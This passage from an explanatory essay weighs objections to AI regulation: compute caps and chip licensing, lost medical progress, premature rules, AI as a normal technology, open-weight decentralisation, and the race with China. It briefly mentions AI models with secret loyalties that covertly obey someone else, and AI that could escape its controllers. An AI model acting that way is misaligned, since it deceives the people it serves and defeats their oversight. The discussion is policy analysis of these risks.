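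Aguirre would prohibit a runaway to superintelligence and have strong institutions manage the general AI systems that already exist. He thinks prohibition is practical because the most capable systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are scarce and hard to make. Manufacturers could build in controls that make a chip report its location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless someone keeps renewing its licence. He also proposes capping any training run at 10^27 operations.

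A fixed cap on computation would allow more capable models over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the cap today would fit under it in a little over two years (log₂(10) × 8 months). Progress might be slower under a cap, since nobody could run the largest experiments, but governments would still have to keep lowering the limit.

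Whoever renewed the licences could switch off a rival's AI and leave their own running. Requiring chips to have approval from, say, three of five governments would be safer, but decisions would take longer.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), a blunter proposal drafted in March, would halt new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public. This could slow the whole industry, but it would also protect companies that already have data centres from new competitors.

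### Lost growth and cures

The investor Marc Andreessen, one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will cause deaths. He called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

About 60 million people die every year. If AGI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, and regulation delayed it by a month, the delay would lead to roughly 500,000 deaths. That is a strong reason not to delay AGI for paperwork. But if the month were spent on testing that reduced the chance of an accident that kills all eight billion people by more than 1 in 16,000, the delay would save more lives on average than it lost. The risk of a permanent dictatorship can't be converted into deaths this way, so people who agree on every number could still disagree about the delay.

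Regulation can hold back medicine. In 1962 Congress began requiring drug companies to prove that new drugs work. The number of new drugs per year fell by more than half over the rest of the decade, and the economist Sam Peltzman blamed most of the drop on the law. But the Food and Drug Administration had just kept thalidomide off the American market, while in other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children.

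Amodei shares Andreessen's worry when it comes to the products of AI. He says a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, and that AI will overload this system unless regulators change it, for instance by accepting computer simulations in place of some animal tests. A month of testing an AI model adds about 1 per cent to that wait. Governments could therefore test frontier AI strictly and still make the total wait much shorter by approving drugs faster.

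This works against people who object to testing, but it doesn't help the supporters of a long pause. Pausing AI development for ten years could delay some cures by as long. The number of cures delayed depends on what limits medical progress. A pause would do patients little harm at first if laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can put through trials, but a great deal if laboratories need better AI to work out how ageing happens.

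### Rules written too early

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill's first version would have made developers certify, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capabilities. Ball warned that this would in effect outlaw new open-weight models, because developers can't guarantee what other people will do with them. He supports the later SB 53, which makes companies describe their precautions but mostly lets them choose which ones to take.

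The EU's experience supports Ball's argument. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on such models.

Amodei writes from experience at Anthropic that with a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that hardly matter can take up "95% of our compliance efforts", while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. A company can revise its own list much faster than a legislature can revise a law.

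Waiting is also risky, because by the time people understand a technology's effects, it may be too established to control easily. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. With the disclosure laws, legislators are trying to avoid it by collecting evidence first and writing stricter rules later. That evidence can also be used to test Ball's view. Legislators should stick to disclosure and broad duties if the worst incidents each year keep falling outside the previous year's rules, but if the same few dangers keep coming up, they know enough to write specific rules. The first year's result was mixed, since SB 53 names cyberattacks, the main problem in 2026, but its threshold is so high that it may have missed the actual cases.

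Rules about control should stay relevant longer than technical standards. Lawmakers can decide that a model sold to the army must not secretly obey someone else, or that the courts should have the same AI as the president, without knowing how AI will work in 2030. Ball's objection is a good reason to keep lists of required tests out of a statute, but it barely applies to rules like these.

### AI as a normal technology

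In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity did. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and banks will also adopt AI slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm. That leaves time for courts and existing regulators to adapt. If an AI system misreads a scan, for example, the patient can already sue the hospital.

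Some critics of these limits support other new rules, such as those on transparency and incident reporting. They also want society to become more resilient, so that it can absorb attacks and errors. They oppose attempts to keep advanced AI in a few trusted hands, partly because this would itself concentrate power.

So far the economy looks much as they expected. Productivity growth in the United States is still ordinary, although models can now do many tasks that take a skilled person a day.

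Their account fits AI companies less well. Amodei says that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major labs. A lab can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals to reorganise, and so can a head of state who wants to monitor his opponents faster. AI could therefore give a few people unusual power even if it is a normal technology for nearly everyone else.

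Existing law also depends on people to enforce it, including the soldiers who refuse to join a coup.

Two developments would help to settle the argument. If AI can do nearly all mental work by 2030 but output per hour is still growing by about 2 per cent a year, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the pace. And if a court hearing California's lawsuit against OpenAI uses existing laws to make the company supervise its agents properly, there will be less need for a special AI law, at least for accidents.

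### Decentralisation as the better check

Many programmers think the best protection against concentrated power is for everyone to have the same AI. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing would give big companies and the state the full power of AI, while everyone else got only what those institutions chose to release. He compared this to the time before the Enlightenment, when elites tried to keep education to themselves. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more selective about which technologies to promote. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he favours speeding up those that help people defend themselves, such as secure software and better vaccines.

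Open-weight models make some abuses harder. Anyone can test one for secret loyalties in as much detail as they like, whereas the public can see only a closed model's output. If a newspaper runs an open-weight model on its own computers, a president can't quietly cut off its access.

Distributing AI models widely does less to equalise power than Howard hopes, because the chips stay concentrated, and whoever has the most chips can run the most copies of a model.

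Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back, so the case for openness depends on whether defenders can keep up with attackers. They have a chance with software, because a company can fix a flaw in days and send the repair to every customer overnight. Biological defences usually take longer. Covid vaccines arrived unusually fast, but American regulators didn't authorise the first one until eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage in biology, and expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than cyberattacks.

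A sensible regulator might therefore leave most open models alone and restrict the ones that give real help with biological weapons. To identify them, it would need to compare how far novices get in realistic laboratory work with and without a model. If the model makes no difference, Howard's case for releasing it is very strong.

### The race with China

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future wouldn't be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He feared that rules in democracies would let an autocracy gain control of the technology. The objection is serious even to someone who cares only about concentrated power, because the Chinese Communist Party already has more control over its people than any American president has had.

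Amodei agrees about the stakes. He writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But he draws a different conclusion about rules, and wants a coalition of democracies to share safety standards and deny advanced chips to its adversaries. He thinks export controls have contributed greatly to America's lead.

How far a rule sets a country back in the AI race depends on whether it delays releasing AI or developing it. Suppose American labs are six months ahead. If they have to test each model for a month before selling it, they can carry on with research during the tests, so they keep their six-month lead in the laboratory and customers wait a month longer. If they stop development for a year and China doesn't, they end up six months behind. The race is therefore a weak argument against audits but a strong one against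 a pause by one country alone. Aguirre and Sanders both recognise this, and call for international agreements.

China also regulates its own companies. Since 2023, they have had to undergo a government security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. The main purpose is censorship, but Chinese labs have stayed within months of American labs despite the requirement.

It is harder to say whether China would accept a limit on development. Its leaders have their own reasons to fear a technology that could escape their control or give a rival faction an advantage. Much depends on whether each side could catch the other cheating. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much electricity as about 800,000 American homes and is easy to see from space, but satellite images can't show what its chips are doing.

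In 1963, during the nuclear arms race, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. An agreement on AI would probably begin in the same way, with the largest training runs, because those are the hardest to hide.
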